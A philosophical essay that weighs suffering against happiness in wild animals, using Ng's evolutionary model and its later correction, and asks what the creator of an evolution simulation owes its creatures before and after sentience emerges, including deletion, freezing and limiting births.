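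Suppose a pair of fish has 1,000 young and two survive to breed. If each early death has a net value of −1, the 998 deaths add up to −998, and each survivor's life must have a net value of +499 to offset them.

Whether +499 is a lot depends on what −1 stands for. If dying is the only thing the young ever feel, and the survivors' happiness is as intense as the young's distress, the survivors need the following amounts of happiness.

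| Young that can feel when they die | How long dying takes | Happiness each survivor needs |
|---|---|---|
| All 998 | 3 days | 35,928 hours (about four years) |
| All 998 | 1 hour | 499 hours (about three weeks) |
| All 998 | 10 minutes | 83 hours |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 8 hours |

All four rows describe the same 1,000 young and the same two survivors, but for the family to break even, the survivors need more than 4,000 times as much happiness in the first row as in the last. If their happiness is only a tenth as intense as the distress, every figure is ten times larger. The survivors would then need about three and a half days of mild pleasure in the last row, which a fish might well have, and 41 years in the first, which is longer than most fish live. If the survivors' lives are bad on balance, the family can't break even.

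The young may also feel something before they start to die. For example, a hatchling might feed for two days, with pleasure one twentieth as intense as the distress of its death, before a predator kills it in ten minutes. Its pleasure would be equivalent to 2.4 hours at the intensity of that distress, so its short life would be good on balance, and the survivors' happiness would not be needed to offset it. A hatchling that never finds food and spends the same two days starving has a very bad life. The number of young that die early is therefore much less informative than how they live and die.

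The argument is also weaker for animals that have few young. If a pair of starlings hatches 20 chicks in total and two survive, there are 18 early deaths. If each death counts as −1, each survivor needs only +9 to balance them. The argument is strongest for small animals with enormous broods, but it is mostly these animals whose capacity to feel is most doubtful, especially in the first hours of life.

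### Ng's model and the mistake in it

Ng also made a mathematical argument. He asked why animals suffer at all, since a hungry animal would still have a reason to eat if starving were merely less pleasant than eating. He answered that motivating an animal takes fewer resources if it can suffer as well as feel pleasure.

In Ng's model, E is the enjoyment of a creature that succeeds in breeding and S is the suffering of one that fails. The gap between the two outcomes, E + S, motivates the creature. Producing enjoyment uses up an amount C_E of energy and tissue, and producing suffering uses up C_S. Ng assumes that equal amounts of enjoyment and suffering use equal resources, and that each extra unit of either feeling uses more than the one before. Producing a wide gap therefore takes fewer resources with some pleasure and some pain than with pleasure alone.

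Now suppose that n creatures fail for every one that succeeds. The cost of suffering arises n times, so selection makes E + S as large as it can within the budget

C_E + nC_S = constant

The solution is

nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of cost would produce. At the best split, a little more spending on a failure's suffering would produce n times as much extra feeling as the same spending on a success's enjoyment. Because returns diminish, this happens only when selection spends less on each failure than on each success, so each failure suffers less than each success enjoys. Ng called this a kind of God-made fairness, because the worse a creature's odds are, the less it suffers for failing compared with what it would have enjoyed.

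But there are also more failures. Ng concluded from a graph that their combined suffering, nS, must still be greater than E, and he called this result the Buddhist premise. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019), which he later wrote with Zach Groff, shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from diminishing returns alone, because it depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose there are four failures for every success, and each failure suffers 1 unit.

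| Feeling produced at cost C | Enjoyment of the success | Suffering of the four failures | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C^(3/4) | 64 | 4 | 16 times as much enjoyment |
| C^(1/2) | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| C^(1/3) | 2 | 4 | Twice as much suffering |

Returns diminish in all three rows, so all three satisfy Ng's original assumptions. But suffering is guaranteed to predominate only if the square of the function also shows diminishing returns, as the square of C^(1/3) does. There is no biological evidence on whether the real function meets this condition.

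Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic function, partly because perception is often logarithmic. People can tell an 11-centimetre line from a 10-centimetre one, but not a 101-centimetre line from a 100-centimetre one. In this version, a cost of C produces ln(aC + 1) units of feeling, and M is the average budget for each creature. When failures vastly outnumber successes, suffering predominates if aM is greater than 1, and enjoyment does if it is less. Nobody knows the value of aM for any animal. Groff and Ng suggest tentatively that M might reflect how intense a creature's experience is, in which case more intensely conscious animals would be worse off.

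The model gives a result that is hard to believe when extended to the fish with 1,000 young. With 499 failures for every success and the function C^(3/4), a survivor's enjoyment would be about 124 million times as great as the suffering of a hatchling that dies. This is a reason to doubt that one simple formula holds over such a range, and so to distrust the model whether it predicts more suffering or more enjoyment.

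The August 2025 post *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* dismisses the correction for a similar reason, arguing that we can learn little about how animals live from such oversimplified models. If so, we can learn little from Ng's original model either, and pessimists have to rely on the surplus offspring alone. Groff writes in *How much do wild animals suffer?* that the new paper doesn't show that enjoyment predominates, but that it gives people who relied on the old result a reason to pause.

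One idea from the model does apply to the surplus offspring. A child who loses a leg becomes much less likely to have children, so agony is a useful deterrent. A hatchling with one chance in 500 of growing up has less to lose, and a good meal may be worth a serious risk of injury. Selection might therefore give it a strong appetite and little fear. A commenter on *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* suggests that its psychology could be very alien to us, so we may be wrong to imagine its death as we would a child's.

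This could easily be false of real animals. Even a hatchling with little chance of surviving does better if it flees a predator, and terror may be what makes it flee. Fainter pain might also save almost no energy in a brain the size of a pinhead. Groff and Ng themselves say their model would be less informative if the main job of feelings is to focus attention or regulate mood, rather than to reward success and punish failure. In *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, Veit and Browning (2021) also find problems with Ng's model, although they support the science he wanted to found.

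### Is most of a wild life good?

Browning and Veit argue in the environmental magazine The Revelator that most animals have positive experiences throughout their lives. An animal that survives for a year spends most of that time feeding, resting, exploring or looking after itself. Dying, which people tend to picture when they think of wild animals suffering, takes up only a small part of the year. If the ordinary activities feel even slightly good, their combined pleasure could outweigh the suffering of a bad death.

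Research on captive animals gives this some indirect support. *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (Veit, 2025) describes pigs that hurt their noses trying to root in concrete floors, and hens that become frustrated when they can't bathe in dust or build a nest. If being unable to do these things is so unpleasant, doing them is presumably satisfying, and wild animals can do them every day. But rooting may only relieve an urge, as scratching relieves an itch, and relief from something unpleasant isn't the same as enjoyment.

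Wild animals also get frustrated. According to Veit, a reward that is missing, late or smaller than expected can cause frustration and then anger. Orangutans show frustration when others ignore their signals, and hens show it when researchers put food under a transparent cover. An animal that has to find all its own food must get frustrated often.

In *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Kyle Johannsen argues that most sentient wild animals that reach maturity probably have lives worth living, but that they are a small minority of those born, and that the vast majority have bad lives. This is a plausible reading of the evidence for species with large broods, but it holds only if the young are sentient when they die and have had little enjoyment by then. Browning and Veit's argument gives us reason to question the second condition, at least for young animals that live long enough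 to feed.

In *The Value of Wild Nature* (2021), Clare Palmer, who works on animal and environmental ethics, argues that Johannsen needs much more evidence for the claim in his earlier book that most wild animals lead miserable lives. The missing evidence is mainly about what the animals' lives feel like to them and how to compare the good parts with the bad. Evidence about how many die young is less of a problem, since biologists can count those deaths for many species.

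*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, doubts that anyone will ever be able to weigh wild animals' suffering against their happiness. It asks how many hours of eating grass would offset five minutes of being eaten alive. Someone who says ten hours and someone who says ten thousand will disagree about whether a gazelle's life was good, even if they have watched the same gazelle from birth to death.

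Neither side has established whether animals' lives contain more suffering or more happiness overall. The pessimists have a good case about species with huge broods, if the young can feel and die slowly, and the optimists have a good case about long-lived animals that raise a few young. A creator who needs to know the total therefore can't rely on either answer, because a confident claim that animal life is good on balance is as much a guess as the claim that it is bad. Still, hardly anyone on either side denies that a great many animals suffer severely.

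### What would carry over to a simulation

Sandler and Palmer (2025) write in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* that predation, privation and competition are essential features of ecological and evolutionary processes and cause animals to suffer. The creator of a simulation could avoid some of these more easily than others.

Competition would be the hardest to avoid. Animals or programs that can more than replace themselves will multiply until they run short of something, such as food or, in Tierra's case, memory. By simple arithmetic, the average parent can then have only one successful offspring (or two per pair), and the rest have to fail.

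The number of failures can vary, though. If creatures reproduce without mating and each has b young, then b − 1 of them fail for every one that succeeds. If each early death counts as −1, a survivor's life has to be worth +499 to balance the deaths when b is 500, but only +1 when b is 2. With two young per parent, half would still fail, which leaves ample room for selection.

If a simulation's creator lets brood size evolve, selection may favour larger broods that contain more suffering than happiness, because they leave more survivors. In Ng's example, one kind of creature has ten young, of which three survive, and another has five, of which two survive. If a surviving life is worth +2 and an early death −1, the first kind's brood is worth 6 − 7 = −1 and the second kind's is worth 4 − 3 = +1. But the first kind triples in each generation, while the second only doubles. If they start in equal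 numbers and nothing limits their growth, after ten generations there will be about 58 of the first kind for each of the second.

The creator could prevent this by limiting births, and might lose very little by doing so. Ng points out that in the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard model of competing species, the sizes at which populations settle don't depend on how fast the species breed. So a simulation with a lower birth rate could hold just as many adults, with far fewer early deaths. The creator could also keep the population below the maximum its food supply can support. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests that reducing crowding could improve the welfare of wild animals too.

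Selection can also work without predators, but they may evolve anyway, as parasites did in Tierra. A creator who wants a world without predators has to block every way one creature could benefit from harming another, and creatures will keep evolving ways that the creator missed.

It is even less clear how much pain the creatures would feel. Ng's model assumes that intense feelings use more resources than mild ones, but in a computer, storing −1,000 as a pain signal can take as much memory as storing −1. If strong signals use no extra resources, neither the original model nor the corrected one applies, so neither gives a reason to expect pain to stay mild. However, a stored number doesn't necessarily measure how much something hurts. Intense feelings may also have other drawbacks that carry over to a simulation. Groff and Ng mention that an intense feeling could distract an animal from whatever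 else it needs to do.

If signals of pleasure and pain used no resources, Ng's reason for expecting suffering at all would no longer apply. He thought selection produces pain because a large difference in pleasure takes too many resources. Without that constraint, selection would not favour a scale from misery to contentment over Pearce's scale from contentment to bliss, provided that both led to the same behaviour. The creatures' feelings might then depend on how the creator happened to set up the first ones that could learn.

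Veit argues that negative emotions help animals survive, but that this only partly explains why animals suffer, because an all-powerful God could have chosen from an almost unlimited range of other animals. The creator of a simulation has fewer options and knows less about them. Some unpleasantness may also be hard to remove from any creature that learns by comparing what it gets with what it expected, because frustration seems to be a response to that difference. But natural selection doesn't require animals to be eaten alive, which is far worse than the frustration of a hen that can't reach its food.

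### What watching the creatures could settle

Biologists have difficulty finding out how most young fish die because the fish are tiny, scattered and soon eaten. The creator of a simulation can record every birth and death, including what caused each death and how long it took. These records would make the first two columns of the table about the fish much easier to fill in, except for the question of which young could feel anything. The creator could also run the same world with different brood sizes or food supplies and compare the results.

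Measuring happiness would be much harder. Veit notes that scientists can't assess conscious feelings directly, so they infer them from an animal's choices, calls, facial expressions, hormones and nervous system, and signs of distress such as repetitive, compulsive movements. They can trust these signs partly because other mammals are related to us and have similar brains, but a creature that evolved in a simulation wouldn't be related to us.

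The creatures' choices would give the creator some evidence of how they weigh suffering against happiness. If a creature repeatedly risks a painful bite for an hour of good feeding, the hour seems to be worth more to it than the risk. But selection favors choices that leave more descendants, whether or not they make the creature happy. Animals risk terrible injuries for a chance to mate, and that doesn't prove mating feels good enough to be worth the injuries.

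The creator also can't locate the neutral point from a creature's choices between two experiences. Someone who prefers a sprained ankle to a broken leg doesn't enjoy the sprain. The creator could offer a third option, such as a lever that makes the creature feel nothing for the next hour. If a creature understood the lever and kept pulling it, that would be fairly good evidence that its hours were bad. But a creature that never pulled it might have evolved to avoid losing consciousness when predators were around, and a hatchling that lives for three days wouldn't have time to learn what the lever did.

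All of these tests require creatures that may already be suffering, so they can't tell a creator in advance whether producing such creatures is acceptable. The counting can start much earlier, while everything in the simulation is still too simple to feel. At that stage a creator can measure brood sizes, death rates and how long creatures take to starve. If most of them die slowly from lack of food, and nothing in the settings would change that, the creator has a strong warning that sentient creatures would die the same way if they evolved in the same world.

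## What a creator owes once sentient creatures exist

Suppose the creator misses or ignores that warning, and sentient creatures evolve. The case for stopping relied on the premise that stopping harms no one. This is now false, because switching off the computer would end every life in the simulation, including any that were going well.

This doesn't mean the creator has to let evolution continue. The original argument still applies to creatures that don't exist yet, so the creator has to decide both how to treat the living ones and whether to let them reproduce.

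### Suffering that has already happened

Whether a simulation continues or stops, the creatures that starved in it will still have starved. A creator who has run it through millions of years of hunger may feel that stopping now would make all that suffering pointless, and someone else may feel that a world with such a history should not go on. Both are appealing to a past that neither choice can change.

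In the earlier example with invented numbers, the animal stage was worth −1,000 and the civilisation +3,000. If the civilisation had a one-in-five chance of arising, the expected value of the whole simulation was −400, and a total utilitarian would have advised against starting it. But once the animal stage is over, the −1,000 is part of the total whatever the creator does. Continuing has an expected value of +600 and stopping adds nothing, so the same total utilitarian, with the same estimate of the chances, should now want the simulation to continue.

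It is consistent to hold that a simulation was wrong to start but that there is now reason to continue it, but a creator could exploit this. Someone who can't justify starting a simulation could start it anyway, wait until the worst was over, and then truthfully say that stopping would only throw away the good part. That would be a reason to continue, but it wouldn't excuse having started. This risk gives anyone who objects to such simulations a reason to object before one begins.

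Past suffering can still matter indirectly, by affecting what the creator should do for living and future creatures. It is evidence of how the same conditions will affect the next generation, and a surviving creature that was hurt may have a claim to be looked after.

Restoring a simulation from a saved copy doesn't undo the suffering that came after the save. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) describes someone who runs a simulated world and can change its past by returning to a save point. If there was a famine after the save point, the creatures still felt it when the computer ran it, even though it never happened in the restored world's history. Replacing the new copy with the old one also kills every creature born since the save point, because it deletes them.

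### Four options for the same creatures

Suppose 1,000 sentient creatures are alive. If nothing changes, 900 of them have bad lives ahead, worth −2 each, and 100 have good ones, worth +10 each, for a total of −800. If the creator provides food and medicine, the 900 will have lives worth +3 each and the 100 will have lives worth +12 each, for a total of +3,900. These totals don't yet include later generations.

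Hedonistic utilitarians compare only the total pleasure and suffering that each option would produce. On the deprivation account, death is bad for someone because, and to the extent that, it takes away a good life they would otherwise have had. Rights theorists think some beings have claims against being killed or harmed, and that a better total doesn't override those claims.

| Option | Hedonistic utilitarian | Deprivation account | Rights theorist |
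|---|---|---|---|
| Painless deletion | 0 | A loss for 100 compared with no change, and for all 1,000 compared with better conditions | Wrong, except for a creature whose suffering nothing can relieve |
| Freezing with the state saved | 0 until someone restarts them | A loss if nobody restarts them and their lives would have been good | Acceptable for a time, with a good reason |
| Continuing unchanged | −800 | Worse than death for 900 | A failure of the creator's duties |
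| Continuing with better conditions | +3,900 | Best for all 1,000 | Required, if the creator can do it |

If the creatures had already endured 50,000 units of suffering, every figure in the utilitarian's column would fall by 50,000 and the ranking would stay the same.

All three views favour better conditions here. They disagree about why deletion is bad and about when something else could justify it.

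### Is a painless death bad for the one who dies?

A creator could delete every creature between two steps of the processor, so that none of them felt anything. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it isn't there, and once it comes we no longer exist. But on the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in 1970, you can lose something without noticing the loss, and a creature that would have enjoyed another five years is worse off for dying now. Stopping the simulation while it contains only microbes deprives nobody, because there isn't yet anyone who could lose something.

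Digital creatures might lose more by dying than animals do. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that if a being on a computer could live indefinitely, it would lose much more by dying than a human usually does. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare an eighty-year-old woman who has ten years left with an artificial twin who has a thousand, and suggest that the twin's death is arguably the greater tragedy. They also think that if a being splits into five nearly identical ones, the death of one of them ten minutes later is less tragic. So a creator who copied a simulation and deleted the copy almost immediately might take little from anyone. The longer the two ran separately, the more deleting the copy would resemble an ordinary killing.

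Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that how bad a death is for a creature depends partly on how closely its mind is connected to the future it loses. If he is right, a hatchling that can't remember yesterday or look forward to tomorrow would lose less by dying than a Phite with the same number of good years ahead.

Hedonistic utilitarians also count the lost happiness, but don't mind whose it is. On their view, deleting the 1,000 creatures and using the computer for new ones with lives worth +5,000 in total would be 1,100 better than looking after the existing ones. Killing usually has bad side effects, such as grief and fear among the survivors, but deleting everyone at once leaves no survivors. A utilitarian could therefore accept an erasure like Daniel's if happier creatures took the victims' place. There would still be a reason to save the old population's files, since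 storage is cheap and someone might later have a spare computer to run them on.

On the deprivation account, this exchange leaves 1,000 creatures worse off, and the newcomers' happiness does not benefit them. But the account covers what is bad for someone, not what anyone may do, so it doesn't settle whether it is permissible to make the exchange. Rights theorists would forbid the exchange.

In *Reality+*, Chalmers also says it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human, and he asks whether we would accept our own simulators, if we had any, killing five of us to save one of them. He finds it somewhat implausible that people count for less because their simulation is brief. In the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), he says that if simulated beings are conscious like us, we shouldn't kill them just because it is convenient, or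 indiscriminately create them and turn them off. This doesn't rule out ending a simulation for a serious reason, and it applies only to minds like ours.

The best excuse for deleting the creatures is that their lives would otherwise be worse than death. Bradley and Saad consider a similar excuse in the case of Emma, an imaginary emulation of a human brain. Her makers put many versions of her through painful tests and delete most of them. The makers might say that their other treatment of her has made continuing to exist worse for her than being destroyed. Bradley and Saad call this perhaps the makers' most promising defence of the deletions, but point out that it can't be part of a defence of everything they did to her.

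A creator who controls the food supply has the same difficulty in describing deletion as a rescue from famine. Deletion takes nothing good from the 900 if they would otherwise go hungry, but it takes 3 units from each of them if they would otherwise be fed, and the creator decides which would happen. Some creatures may be in pain that nothing can relieve, and a painless death could be right for them, as it can be for a dying dog. But the creator can end those lives one at a time. Deleting the whole population out of mercy would also kill the 100 whose lives were good.

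### Is a frozen creature dead?

Freezing the simulation seems to avoid the choice between killing the creatures and letting them suffer. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) defends a similar measure for hypothetical AI systems with the legal rights of persons. It distinguishes a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and saves its state. On their account, suspension restricts a being's liberty but doesn't end its existence. Computers work in clock cycles with tiny pauses between them, so switching a system off only makes one pause longer. A human prisoner experiences detention and loses part of a life to it, whereas a suspended system can later carry on from where it stopped. Alexander and Simon would still make the off-switch subject to periodic or continual safety review.

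This is convincing for a pause that ends. But if nobody ever restarts the creature, it will never experience anything again. It loses everything it would have lost by deletion, so on the deprivation account the two outcomes are equally bad for it. Suppose a hospital keeps a healthy woman under anaesthetic for fifty years, without her ageing, and then demolishes the building with her inside. It would be absurd to say that before the demolition the hospital had only restricted her liberty, even though she was alive the whole time.

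A frozen creature differs from a deleted one because someone could still restart it. The value of that possibility depends on how likely a restart is and what the creature's life would then be like. If the person who restarts it is cruel, the creature would have been better off deleted. A restart also requires that the file survive. If the file has a 2 percent chance of being lost each year, it has about an even chance of lasting 35 years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. Someone must then want to restart the creature and be able to pay for the computer.

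Freezing the creatures is most useful to a creator who needs time to raise money, find out what they need or build them a better world. The creator has to finish that work before restarting them, because a gazelle frozen in a lion's jaws will still be there when it restarts. But a creator who doesn't plan to restart the creatures may freeze them just to avoid admitting to killing them. That would be harder if there were a fixed date for deciding what to do with them and an outsider with the power to insist on a decision.

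### Who owes whom?

A creator might say that the creatures have no right to complain, because they owe their lives to the creator. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer with the example of a robot that has a human's intelligence and capacity for joy and suffering. It costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had.

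Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this with a couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a child and give him eight happy years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than go on paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, and his life was good while it lasted. Almost everyone will agree with Schwitzgebel and Garza that neither fact excuses the killing. Bringing a child into existence doesn't give his parents the right to kill him.

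Schwitzgebel and Garza think that someone who deliberately creates a sentient being becomes responsible for its welfare and owes it more than they would owe a human stranger. An employer's duties are usually too weak a model, and a parent's are closer. For a simulated world, they suggest the duties of a god, because whoever runs it has profound control over the creatures and their surroundings. Those duties probably include making sure that the creatures don't suffer needlessly.

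Their argument is about beings with human-level minds. They also consider a steer that lives happily on a ranch until the rancher kills it for meat, and they aren't sure whether the rancher's similar defence fails. Most creatures in an evolution simulation would be more like the steer than the robot, or simpler still.

*The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* gives a reason for a creator's obligations that also applies to simpler creatures. People who keep pets choose to make the animals vulnerable and dependent without their consent, and so plausibly owe them special care. An owner who lets a dog starve does wrong, though a stranger who walks past a hungry stray may not. The creator of a simulation is more like the owner, even if the creatures are as simple as fish. So continuing the simulation unchanged is worse than merely not intervening in nature.

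The creator's duties to predators and prey can conflict. But unlike a wildlife manager, the creator could let simulated lions hunt imitation gazelles that feel nothing.

### Looking after the living without adding more

A creator can owe existing creatures good lives without owing them descendants. Someone who accepted the original case for stopping could therefore prevent further conception and care for the last generation. This would end evolution without killing any creatures. Zoos already use contraceptives to keep animals from breeding, and many animals that mate without conceiving are unaware that they have missed anything.

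Ending births could seriously harm creatures that want to raise young, as the Phites did. The creator might then have to allow some births and provide for those children too. A total utilitarian would object to ending births in any population whose later generations would be happy.

### When the creator cannot provide for them

The obvious objection to these duties is that they may be impossible to meet, and nobody can have a duty to do something impossible. If 1,000 creatures double in number every generation, there will be about a million after ten generations and a billion after twenty. Even at one cent a month each, a billion creatures would cost $10 million a month.

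A creator may not be able to provide for every creature, but they could have foreseen this, and it was a reason not to begin. Someone who adopts 200 dogs with enough money to feed 20 may be unable to feed the rest, but they were wrong to adopt so many. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that the makers of Emma, a digital being in their example, can hardly claim self-defence for deleting her when they created her knowing the danger she posed.

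This reply doesn't work against every creator. The programmers in Merali's example created people by accident, and even a careful creator can go bankrupt. The other 180 dogs also still need to be fed, whoever is to blame.

But a creator who is short of money usually has cheaper options than deletion. Ending births keeps the cost from growing. The creator can also run the simulation more slowly. At a tenth of the speed, it needs roughly a tenth of the processing each month, and the creatures notice nothing because everything around them slows down too. A simulated year still takes about as much processing, but the creator has ten times as long to pay for it. Freezing the creatures requires little more than storage and gives the creator time to look for someone else to take over.

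If all of this fails, the creator is no longer like Ana and Vijay, who had the money but wanted a boat. Painless deletion may then be the least bad option for creatures that would otherwise starve. To make such cases rarer, a regulator could require creators to set money aside before they start. Before a mining company digs, many governments already require it to guarantee the cost of cleaning up the site.

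### The last harmless place to stop

Yudkowsky gave a more general warning in "Can't Unbirth a Child", his 2008 essay on creating sentient AI. According to MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Can't Unbirth a Child*, the essay advises people who have more power than they probably should to avoid doing things that can't be undone, such as creating a new sentient being. Yudkowsky notes that you can always make a nonsentient thing sentient later, but you can't do the reverse. Deleting a sentient creature kills it, which is very different from never having created it.

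He also imagines trillions of new artificial people who are peaceful, support themselves and want above all to make giant cheesecakes. If they asked for the vote, humans would have to either let them fill most of the galaxy with cheesecake or oppress people who matter as much as humans do. He advises against creating them. An evolution simulation carries a similar risk, because nobody chooses what its creatures will want, and the creator can't ignore those wants once the creatures have moral status.

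While everything in the simulation is still single-celled and feels nothing, the creator can delete it, freeze it for ever or neglect it without wronging anyone inside. After sentience emerges, deletion kills creatures that can feel, permanent freezing is no better for those with good lives ahead, and neglect lets them starve. Caring for them properly may take more resources than the creator has. The last chance to stop without wronging anyone therefore comes just before sentience emerges. Nobody knows exactly when that is, so the creator has a strong reason to stop well before it. Stopping too early only delays whatever the creator hoped to learn, but the creator can't undo suffering that has already happened.

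Total utilitarians may still want to continue the simulation for the sake of a later civilisation. But it is harder for them to defend a plan to run it, see how the creatures fare, and switch it off if their lives turn out badly. They have to count everything the creatures suffer before the creator decides, and the future happiness that any creatures doing well would lose when the simulation stops.
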